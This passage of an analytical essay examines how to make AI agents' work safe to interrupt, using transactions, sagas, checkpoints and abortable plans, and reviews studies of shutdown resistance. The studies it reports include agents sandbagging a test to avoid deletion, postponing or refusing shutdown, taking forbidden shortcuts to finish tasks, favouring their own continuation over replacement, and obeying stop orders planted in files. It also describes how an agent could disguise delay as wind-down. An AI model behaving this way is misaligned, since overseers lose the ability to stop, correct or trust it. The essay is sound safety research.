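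Another pair of scenarios gave the opposite result. Agents took a short knowledge test, and in one version a high score would lead to their replacement and the deletion of their weights. They answered wrongly on purpose in 24% of those runs, compared with 5% of runs where the score had no such consequence. No clinic or patient stood to lose anything, so protecting other people can't explain the difference.

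These comparisons show tendencies across many runs, but not why an agent is asking for another hour on a particular night. An agent that cares about the hospital and one that wants to keep running could send the same message, so the operator has to decide from the plan, the system logs and how much damage the agent could do in an hour.

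## Arranging work so that it can be stopped safely

If stopping a data migration at hour 5 did no damage, an operator wouldn't have to judge the agent's motives at that point. Decades ago, database engineers worked out several ways to make interruption safe, because a crash also stops work without warning.

The ten-hour migration described above leaves 200 units of damage if it stops between hours 3 and 7, while the records are split between two databases. By hour 9 the agent has only 30 units left to lose. The agent could change the job's value profile by organizing the same work differently.

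### All changes or none

A *transaction* is a group of changes that takes effect as a whole or not at all, a property engineers call *atomicity*. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, compares it to a wedding. The couple may negotiate for years, and each can walk away until saying "I do". Once both have said it, the minister pronounces them married.

Many databases achieve this with a log:

1. For every change, the database records the old value and the new value in storage that survives a crash.
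2. When all the changes are ready, it adds one last entry, the *commit record*.
3. If the work stops before that entry exists, the database uses the log to put the old values back. If the work stops afterwards, it uses the log to complete any changes that the crash destroyed.

Suppose the agent runs the whole migration as one transaction. If somebody stops it at hour 5, the database rolls back the changes and the company is where it started, at 0 instead of −200. The rollback doesn't require the agent, so the operator can stop the agent immediately.

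But the migration is now a completion-only task, and the agent's interruption loss is 100 units until the commit. That is a third of what it would have lost at hour 5 of the original migration, but more than three times what it would have lost at hour 9. So a transaction protects the company from a badly timed stop but can give the agent more reason to resist one.

The protection can also make other programs wait. They mustn't act on a change that the database may still undo, so the database usually locks the records until the commit. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) point out in *Sagas* that long transactions delay shorter and more common ones. The airline and bank transactions of 1981 lasted a second or two, but here customers might be unable to change an order for ten hours. Gray also expected deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for the other, to increase with the fourth power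 of a transaction's size, so doubling the size would produce 16 times as many.

A migration is even harder to stop safely because two databases have to commit together. A coordinating program first checks that both are ready. Once a database has confirmed that it is ready, it can't back out on its own, so if the coordinator stops then, both databases may have to wait with their records locked. An agent that people may need to stop at any time is therefore a poor choice of coordinator.

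### Working on a copy

The early business computers that Gray describes updated their main records by reading the old master tape together with the day's transactions and writing a new tape. This left the old tape unchanged, so it was still good if a run failed.

The agent can do the same by leaving the old database in service while it fills the new one. It checks the copy, then switches the company's software to it in a single step. Customers can keep ordering throughout, but the company needs room for two databases, and the agent has to keep updating the new one with changes customers make after it copies their records. As with a transaction, the value of the work is 0 until the switch and 100 after it.

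Neither method can reverse what Gray calls *real* actions, such as dispensing cash from a machine. A program has to hold these back until the commit. The migrating agent would hold the emails that give customers their new account numbers and send them only after the switch. This isn't always possible, since an agent that needs a customer's answer to continue can't wait until the end to ask.

### Steps that undo earlier steps

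Gray's example of a job too long for one transaction is booking a trip. A travel agent books flights, a car and a hotel with different companies. If the customer changes their mind, the travel agent can't erase the bookings and has to cancel each one. Such a cancellation is a *compensating transaction*. Gray suggested that the system keep a list of these as the job proceeds. If no program could undo a step, its entry might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

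Garcia-Molina and Salem used the term *saga* for a long job split into short transactions that commit one by one. The database guarantees that either all of them finish or it runs compensating transactions to make up for the ones that finished.

The agent could divide the customers into ten groups and spend an hour on each, which locks only one group at a time. If somebody stops it after five groups, compensating transactions move those groups back. Suppose moving each group back does 1 unit of harm because its customers have already received emails about their new accounts. The company ends up at −5 and the agent loses 105 units, slightly more than with a single transaction.

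Other people can use the records before a saga is over, which makes undoing harder. Suppose the agent adds 100 to a customer's balance of 500, and the customer then spends 30, which leaves 570. If the agent undoes its change by restoring the old balance of 500, it erases the purchase. Subtracting the 100 instead gives 470, which is correct. Gray proposed recording the difference rather than the old value where possible, but added that nobody knew how far this would generalize.

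Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, found the same problem with the kind of edits that AI agents make to files. They had a second writer change a file after the agent's edit, then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved file erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. A method that compared the original, the agent's version and the current version removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the changes were in different paragraphs. In the other four, where both changes were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

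### Checkpoints and small commits

A *checkpoint* is a saved state from which work can resume. It lets whoever continues a half-finished migration avoid starting again, but it doesn't make the half-finished migration useful to the company.

Saving takes time too. Suppose each save takes C minutes, the agent saves every T minutes, and interruptions come every M minutes on average, each destroying about half an interval of work. The share of working time lost is then roughly

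C/T + T/(2M).

If a save takes 3 minutes and interruptions come every ten hours on average, saving once an hour loses 10% of the time. Saving every ten minutes loses 31%, nearly all of it to the saves, and saving every five hours loses 26%, nearly all of it to repeated work. An hour is the best interval here, as given by the formula √(2CM), where C is the time a save takes and M is the average time between interruptions.

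An AI agent needs its context, meaning the text it is working from, restored along with its files. Otherwise, it might return to the old files with notes recording that the work was done. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and environment together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites several recent studies in which restoring a checkpoint could repeat actions in the outside world, unless the checkpoint recorded which ones had already happened. The migrating agent, for example, might email every customer twice. One system, Planarian, therefore combines a snapshot of local files with a list of compensating actions for changes elsewhere, but the list helps only if such actions exist and succeed.

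Small commits go further than checkpoints because each finished part stays in use. The agent again moves ten groups of customers, but nobody moves them back after a stop. The company's software has to look up which database holds each customer's data, and somebody has to build that feature first. The groups also can't depend on each other, so customers who share an account have to move together.

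The table compares these arrangements, ignoring the extra time they take. With small commits, each group is worth 8 units once it has moved, and the last 20 units come when the company can turn off the old database. The checkpoint row assumes a 70% chance that somebody will resume and finish the job after a stop at hour 5, and a 90% chance after a stop at hour 9. It also assumes that the agent cares only that the migration gets done. In the other rows, nobody resumes the job.

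| Arrangement | Value if stopped at hour 5 | Loss | Value if stopped at hour 9 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original migration | −200 | 300 | 70 | 30 |
| One transaction, or a copy | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Saga that moves everything back | −5 | 105 | −9 | 109 |
| Copy with checkpoints | 70 | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| Ten small commits | 40 | 60 | 72 | 28 |

If the agent gains by resisting whenever a stop would lose it more than 40 units, it resists until the end with a single transaction, a copy or a saga. With small commits, it stops resisting once it has moved eight groups. With checkpoints, it already accepts a stop at hour 5, but only because it expects somebody to resume the work. If it didn't, its potential loss would return to 100 units. With small commits, five groups that have already moved keep their value whatever happens next.

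### A short way to a safe state

A computer can't undo physical work by running a log backwards. A driverless car that can't continue its trip has to reach a *minimal risk condition*, which usually means standing still out of traffic. A car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour that brakes fairly firmly, at 4 metres per second squared, needs 7.5 seconds and about 110 metres to stop, and longer if it has to reach the hard shoulder.

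Getting to the safe state can also do harm. In October 2023, one of Cruise's driverless cars hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Staying still would have been safer, but the car's software had misjudged what had happened.

In the original migration, winding down at hour 5 means spending an hour restoring the old database. The designers might add a quicker fallback that makes both databases read-only within a minute, so that staff can still look up orders and nothing gets worse. The operator could then choose between this fallback and the full restoration.

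### Plans that contain a way out

Switching an agent off doesn't necessarily stop what it has started. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, illustrated this with an AI that builds self-replicating nanomachines to paint a car pink. Pressing the AI's shutdown button stops the AI, but the machines may carry on. Yudkowsky called a plan *abortable* if people can, at any moment, turn it into one that has very little effect on the world. To make the car-painting plan abortable, the AI would have to design the machines so that a single instruction made them and all their copies quietly destroy themselves.

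The agent should minimize the combined impact of the abort and the part of the plan already carried out, so it has to plan how to stop before it begins. In the migration, it would prepare and test the restoration before hour 3. It might also give each helper program a permission that expires after five minutes unless somebody renews it, so that the helpers stop soon after the agent does.

This resembles Carey and Everitt's caution condition, and it is just as hard to define. If the agent corrected 500 wrong addresses along the way, an abort that put everything back would also bring back the wrong addresses, which most companies wouldn't want. The agent also has to reject any plan that can't be aborted, even if it is faster. Because an abort returns the world to roughly where it started, the agent has about as much to lose with an abortable plan as with a transaction.

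### Lost replies and changed requests

An agent can't recover from an interruption if it doesn't know what it has already done. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) studies what happens when a tool carries out a request but its reply gets lost. The agent sees only a timeout, so it may pay a bill twice if it tries again or leave the bill unpaid if it doesn't. Better reasoning can't guarantee the right choice, because the timeout looks the same whether or not the payment went through. The tool has to let the agent check what happened or make repeated requests harmless, for example by giving every payment an identifier and ignoring duplicates.

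In each comparison, Wang changed only the tool's interface and kept the task, failure and agent the same. Before testing language models, Wang ran the safety tests on a persistent database built with SQLite, a widely used database program. The weaker interfaces produced nine duplicate effects after lost replies, and three unsafe commits after records or permissions changed between planning and acting. The interfaces with safeguards produced none.

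Wang then tested three language models: Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards reduced duplicate effects by 57 percentage points and unsafe commits by 50. In every matched pair of runs, the model recovered when the tool could resume an interrupted call and failed to recover when it couldn't. A more careful model can do without some safeguards, though. Tools for verifying the outcome made Qwen and DeepSeek more accurate about whether they had succeeded, but made no difference to GPT, which already avoided those false claims. Wang caused all these failures deliberately, so the figures don't show how often they happen in ordinary use. They do suggest that an agent with good tools would have less need to ask for extra time to find out what it had done.

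Zou and colleagues recorded how many actions a web agent took on each of 165 tasks, then replayed the run and changed the request partway through. In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave it a new starting point. The old starting point stayed in the form, so the agent reported times for the wrong route.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models from late 2025, each completed 78 tasks when the change came a fifth of the way in. When it came four-fifths of the way in, Opus completed 94 and Sonnet 70. Sonnet's drop is small enough to be chance, but Opus's gain suggests that a stronger model can use its partial work and repair what no longer fits. The agent carried on with the task in these tests, so they measure how well it adapts, not whether it would accept a shutdown.

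Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, tested how much work an agent has to throw away when a request changes. Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and isn't fully reversible. It goes back to just before that action, undoes or compensates for what followed, and makes a new plan. In one run, a user planning an event switched from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. The agent kept eight steps and compensated for one.

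In a test of five methods over 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, this selective rollback discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again. Another AI model scored the two methods' results at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The selective method used about 17% more tokens, and all the tools were simulated.

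Few designers of AI agents seem to have built anything like this. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *POLAR* (2026) summarizes two of the exceptions. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans a job and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS divides its work into small transactions, and a separate undo agent reverses the ones that fail a severity check.

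### What nobody can take back

Some actions have no log, copy or compensating step. A surgeon can't operate on a copy of the patient and switch over at the end. Trauma surgeons sometimes stop the bleeding, close the wound temporarily and finish the operation a day or two later. The temporary closure is a kind of checkpoint, but they have to reach it before they can leave.

Waghmare and Sufi count an action as fully restorable only if somebody saved the earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup guarantees only the first condition. The third fails, for example, once an outsider has read a message, because deleting it doesn't make them forget it.

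One paper sorts 536 tools that AI agents can use by how far their effects can be undone. Its draft labels mark 115 of the 203 tools that change anything as irreversible, but the true number may be higher. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with help from an AI, 67 tools were rated harder to undo than in the draft and only 6 were rated easier.

Actions that affect people pose a further difficulty because people respond to them. If an agent wrongly tells a family that the bank has approved their mortgage, they may sell their flat the next day. The agent can send a correction and the bank can pay compensation, but neither will get the family their flat back. As Zhai and colleagues point out, a better planner can't undo such harm once the agent has acted. The designers can only move the action to the end of the job or have a person approve it first.

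### Time to wind down is also time to delay

If no other arrangement makes the work safe to stop, the agent needs time to wind down, and it could use that time for something else. Suppose it is migrating on a copy and its operators ask it to stop at hour 9. If they allow it an hour to wind down, it has just enough time to finish the job, switch over and gain the full 100 units without openly refusing anything. The operators can prevent this by removing its permission to commit as soon as they ask it to stop, while leaving its permission to undo.

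That defence is weaker for the original migration, because the agent has to change both databases to restore the old one. The wind-down removes the damage, which reduces the agent's loss at hour 5 from 300 units to 100. If resisting raises its chance of continuing by 50 percentage points, its expected gain from resisting falls from 150 units to 50. The agent would then be deterred if it lost 60 units by resisting openly. But an agent that is supposed to be working for another hour can disguise its delay as restoration. If it then loses only 40 units by resisting, it resists.

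Something other than the agent should therefore enforce the time limit on winding down. It also helps if a separate program does the restoration, following instructions that people checked before the job began, because the agent can then stop at once. Small commits also shorten the wait. If the agent moves each group of customers in its own transaction, the database undoes any unfinished transaction when the agent stops, and nobody has to give the agent an extra hour.

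## What tests of AI agents show about unfinished work

The fifth premise assumes that an agent resists interruption only when it has enough to lose. But a language model may carry on with a task just because it has started, as a person might stay up until three to finish a bad novel. If so, making its unfinished work more useful would do little to make the model easier to stop.

### Two explanations

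Training that rewards only finished work could produce an agent that weighs what it would lose by being stopped, or one that tends to finish whatever it starts. These two agents should behave differently in some situations.

| Situation | Agent that weighs its loss | Agent with a tendency to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will use the result | Stops | Keeps going |
| The unfinished result is already useful | Resists less | Resists as much as before |
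| An all-or-nothing job is nearly complete | Resists more | May also resist more |
| Resisting wouldn't help the task | Stops | May keep going anyway |

More resistance near the end of a job is therefore weak evidence about which explanation is right. The first two situations are more informative because the task is unfinished but the agent has less to lose.

### Stop requests in the middle of software work

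Biyani and colleagues took 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix faults in existing software; Terminal-Bench 2, in which they carry out tasks by typing commands; and SWE-chat, which contains real developers' sessions with a coding agent. The researchers cut each recording at ten points, inserted each of six stop requests at every point, and asked seven models to respond, which made 63,000 tests. They counted an agent as non-compliant if it postponed the shutdown, refused it or tried to continue the task.

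Non-compliance was rare, at 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. It varied a lot between models. Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below about 0.3% in all three collections. (Between 2 and 6% of replies contained neither a decision to stop nor anything that counted as non-compliance.)

These rates reflect both resistance and suspicion, because some agents doubted that the request was genuine. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant replies came after the signature check had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender is a poor explanation for most of them. On Terminal-Bench, only 11% came after that confirmation.

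In separate runs without the signature check, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5. The researchers also hid stop orders in files that the agents read while working. The agents should have ignored these orders, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 and Fable 5 for one. A model that nearly always stops when asked may therefore do so regardless of who gives the order.

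### The reasons agents gave

Another AI model gave each non-compliant reply a single label for its stated reason. The table shows the most common labels.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The task is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| None | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

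The first two reasons concern unfinished work and together account for a quarter to a third of the non-compliant replies in each collection. The model that postponed a shutdown to submit its completed fix fits the loss account well.

In more than half of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench, the agent gave no reason and continued its technical work, as it probably would if it had a tendency to finish. But a model can weigh its options without writing them down, and the reasons it does write down may not have influenced its choice. Biyani and colleagues therefore treat the labels as descriptions of what agents wrote and make no claim about motives.

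### When nobody will use the work

The message that produced the least non-compliance in all three collections announced that the task was cancelled and that the agent's changes would not be merged into the software. The table compares this message with the other five.

| Reason for the stop | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team cancelled the task | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
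| Human overseer ordered an emergency halt | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| None given | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Production failure needs the resources | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Scheduler issued a shutdown signal | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Token budget is 95% used | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% |

The scheduler's message is a useful comparison because it gives the agent no reason to think its work is unwanted. Combining these rates with the stated reasons shows how often agents cited unfinished work after each message. On Terminal-Bench, about 3.5% of scheduled shutdowns led to a non-compliant reply that put the task first or called it nearly finished, compared with below 0.1% of cancellations. On SWE-chat, the rate fell from about 0.9% after a scheduled shutdown to 0.03% after a cancellation. On SWE-bench, it fell from about 0.5% to 0.1%, but the 0.1% figure is very uncertain because only three replies to a cancellation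 gave such a reason.

This is the best evidence in the study that agents respond to what their work is worth. It isn't a clean test, because the messages differ in other ways and some of the gaps between them are small enough to be chance. In the runs without a signature check, non-compliance was lower after the overseer's halt than after the cancellation (0.9% against 3.1% on SWE-bench, and 3.1% against 5.1% on Terminal-Bench). Cancellation also withdraws the assignment, so an agent that tends to finish whatever it is assigned might stop for that reason, without considering whether anyone would use the result.

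The budget warning told agents to stop immediately, but it seems to have had the opposite effect on some of them. One model hurried to apply its fix before the budget ran out. Without the signature check, this warning produced the most non-compliance of the six, at 21% on SWE-bench and 31% on Terminal-Bench.

### Early and late interruptions

If an agent values only a finished fix, it should lose more from an interruption as the fix nears completion. The SWE-bench results fit this. Non-compliance rose, though not steadily, from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1%.

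But only part of that rise came from agents that called the task nearly finished. Non-compliant replies with that stated reason rose from none in the first tenth to 0.24% of replies in the last, while those with no stated reason rose more, from 0.05% to 0.77%. So the timing fits a growing loss from interruption and a tendency to finish that gets stronger near the end equally well.

On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% just after the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. Much of the early non-compliance came from agents that found the request suspicious, especially Qwen. Without those replies, non-compliance rises from 1.1% at the start to 3.5% just after the middle, then falls to 1.6%. By the last tenth, many agents may have already done the work, so stopping would not have kept them from finishing it, but the researchers didn't measure how much work remained.

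On SWE-chat, the average rate stayed between 1.2% and 1.5% throughout, but Qwen became more compliant later in the sessions while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek became less compliant.

Without the signature check, non-compliance was higher at the end than at the start in both collections the researchers tested, rising from 2.3% to 10% on SWE-bench and from 15% to 23% on Terminal-Bench. These figures are rougher because those runs used only one interruption point for each task and request.

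Position in a recording, which the researchers measured by counting messages, is an unreliable measure of progress. An agent halfway through its messages may have already solved the problem or may still be looking for the fault. The three collections also differed in how they delivered the request, which replaced the latest output in one, came after that output in another, and was the user's next message in the third. We therefore can't attribute the different curves to the kind of work.

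All these tests measure an agent's first reactions to a request. The researchers blocked any further commands, so nobody knows whether the agents that tried to continue would have stopped soon afterward. The tests also don't cover goals that a model might have acquired in training, since every task came from the recording.

### Unclear instructions or a reason to resist

When an agent is told both to finish and to stop, it may be unclear which instruction takes priority. Thorstad recounts an earlier study in which some leading models often resisted a shutdown that would have kept them from finishing a list of mathematics problems. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team re-examined this behavior in three models. The resistance disappeared once the team made clear in the instructions that shutting down took priority and explained how to comply. It didn't return when the team told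 the models that a newer model would replace them.

The team also reused the less clear instructions but moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. All three models then complied every time. A shutdown before submission would have lost the answers to the problems they had already solved. When Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't comply, its written reasoning referred to finishing the task or at least keeping its progress. So the models were in effect doing a completion-only task, and both explanations predict that they would comply once it was complete.

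The DeepMind researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than an innate drive to survive. Gemini's reasoning had often included the question of whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Critics replied that the instrumental argument doesn't depend on an innate drive. A model that resists shutdown so that it can finish its task is following the reasoning that Omohundro described. A clear instruction that overrides this reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning was absent.

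The rule for resisting helps separate the two claims. An instruction to put shutdown first raises k, what the agent loses by resisting. If disobeying is as bad as losing 200 units, an agent with 100 units at stake will stop even though it would prefer to finish. The DeepMind experiment shows that k can be large enough in these models to prevent resistance, but it doesn't show that the interruption loss is zero.

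The two sides also disagree about how reassuring this is. One of the DeepMind researchers argued that goals from a prompt are fairly easy to control, because developers can use the same prompt to tell the model that obeying people comes first. This researcher worried more about a goal that a model carries from one task to another. The critics answered that a model could work out anew in each task that staying on is useful, and that developers can't write an instruction against every unwanted action that might help with a task.

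Thorstad sees the results as a reason not to infer much about shutdown from one study of one task. That seems right, and it applies to the reassuring results as well as the alarming ones.

### What makes agents break a rule to finish

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tried to avoid unclear instructions by using explicit rules and changing one condition at a time. It gave ten models seven office-like tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a short budget. Each task had an official route and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

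| Change in conditions | Change in the share of runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Official route no longer works | +15.7 points |
| Rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 points |
| Rule against the shortcut is vague | +4.8 points |
| Prompt calls the task critical | No change |
| Permitted shortcut no longer helps | −7.6 points |

The last row comes closest to testing whether agents consider what an action will gain them. When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents used it in about 8% of runs if it helped and in fewer than 1% if it didn't. Agents that took shortcuts out of habit would have kept taking them even when they didn't help.

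Calling the task critical made no difference, which is consistent with the loss account because the official route still worked in those runs. Agents completed almost all the tasks whose official route was open, so the shortcut hardly improved their chance of success, and d in the rule was close to zero. A more important task should mean a bigger loss, but the rule multiplies that loss by d, so agents still had almost nothing to gain from the shortcut. Testing the effect of importance would have required raising it while the official route was blocked.

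When the official route was blocked, the number of runs in which the agent took a shortcut rose from 4 to 37 out of 210. An agent that weighs what it stands to lose would behave this way, because the shortcut had become the only way to succeed, and so would an agent that can't leave a task unfinished. In most of the cases the researchers could confirm from the transcripts, the agent had tried the official route first.

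In a small follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck reduced this to 4 of 18, and a reminder of the rules worked equally well. An official way to hand over an unfinished task may make an agent more willing to stop before finishing, much as credit for partial work would. However, only two of the seven tasks involved the agent's own machine or training run shutting down, and other restrictions, such as a rule against moving money between accounts, are not requests to stop.

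### Telling an agent to keep going

Developers often encourage agents to persist because it improves results on long tasks. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how this encouragement affects agents that can't finish a task without breaking a documented rule. They added a line telling the agent to see the task through, and repeated a similar message up to six times if it tried to stop early. Across four models, the share of runs with a violation rose from 29.2% to 58.3%. For the one commercial model, it rose from 0% to 27.1%.

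The product had not changed, so this looks like a tendency to finish that a prompt can strengthen. But the added messages also tell the agent that the user badly wants the task finished, and an agent that cares about the user's wishes might conclude that finishing is worth more than it had thought. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it used only three tasks, in software that already urged agents to complete their work.

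Users can weaken the effect by questioning the agent. For the three openly available models, the violation rate was 68.8% when Lee and colleagues left the persistent agent alone, and 65.3% when a scripted user told it to carry on because they trusted it. The rate fell to 41.7% when the user kept asking the agent why it was confident in what it had just done, close to the 38.9% without the added messages.

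The same messages helped on problems where the agent could keep improving its best solution. Average quality rose from 0.65 with no repeated messages to 0.78 with six, levelling off by the fourth. These are anytime tasks with diminishing returns, so an agent that weighed what it would lose by stopping would have less reason to continue after each round. These agents, however, kept working because a program prompted them to.

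### Effort already spent

An agent's tendency to finish might also grow with the effort it has put in. In people this is called the sunk-cost effect, such as sitting through a dull film because they paid for the ticket. A calculation of what the agent would lose by stopping ignores past effort, because continuing can't recover it.

The evidence for this effect in language models is weak. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports essentially no effect in gpt-oss-120B under any wording or setting tried. The experiment used written scenarios, so an agent in the middle of a long job could behave differently.

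*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested a situation closer to real work. The researchers gave search agents a history of failed searches and recorded whether they changed strategy. A Qwen model became much less likely to switch after only two failed steps, while the other models showed a smaller effect or none. Qwen was also about 8 percentage points less likely to switch when the prompt described the failed work as somebody else's, which attachment to its own effort can't explain. It may have been continuing the pattern in its history, and that tendency can keep an agent going however useful its unfinished work is.

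### Whether models weigh losses at all

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested directly whether models weigh a reward against a threat. Eight models played a game in which choosing a higher number earned more points. In most versions, the highest number also brought something a model might avoid, such as shutdown or deletion, at an intensity from 0 to 10. A model that weighs the two should choose the highest number when the threat is mild and a lower one when it is severe.

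Few models did this consistently. Of 48 combinations of a model and a consequence, 26 showed no detectable trade-off and 5 showed a coherent one. But the models had to answer with a single digit, so they could not reason in writing, and the points were worth nothing outside the game.

Reasoning at length does seem to matter. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. Most models favoured whichever role they had in over 40% of cases. The ordinary version of one Qwen model did so in 77% of cases, while a version trained to reason at length did so in 33%.

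This bias was strongest when the two systems were within 2 percentage points of each other, and it shrank as the replacement's advantage grew. This is consistent with the rule for resisting, which predicts that an agent will give up its own preference once acting on it means forgoing a large enough advantage. But these models were giving advice and had no half-finished task to lose.

The speech-drafting questions from Thornley and colleagues support the same conclusion. Models gave up points for a later shutdown far more often when the trade raised their expected score than when it lowered their score. So some models, at least when answering written questions, consider what they would gain from more time.

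### The missing experiment

No published test seems to have isolated the effect of when work becomes valuable. The coin-collecting agents kept credit for partial work and still chose longer runs, but the researchers had no comparison group without that credit. The cancellation message removed the value of the whole task, so that test can't show how an agent behaves when it has already secured part of the value.

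A suitable and fairly simple experiment would have two agents translate the same ten-chapter book, with each chapter worth 10 units. One agent's publisher releases each chapter as soon as it is ready, while the other's releases only the complete book and discards anything less. The experimenter asks each agent to stop after chapter eight, when both have done the same work and have two chapters left.

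If both agents were sure to finish, being stopped would lose the first agent 20 units and the second 100. An agent that weighs its loss should resist less in the first case, while one that only tends to finish should resist equally in both. A stop request before chapter one would serve as a check, since both agents would then have 100 units to lose and should resist equally under either explanation.

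The experiment would need agents that sometimes resist interruption. If the true rates of resistance were 1% with the second publisher and 0.5% with the first, researchers would need about 4,700 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to ensure that the agent believed the first publisher's promise, because an agent that expects its eight chapters to go unpublished has as much to lose from interruption as one working for the second publisher.
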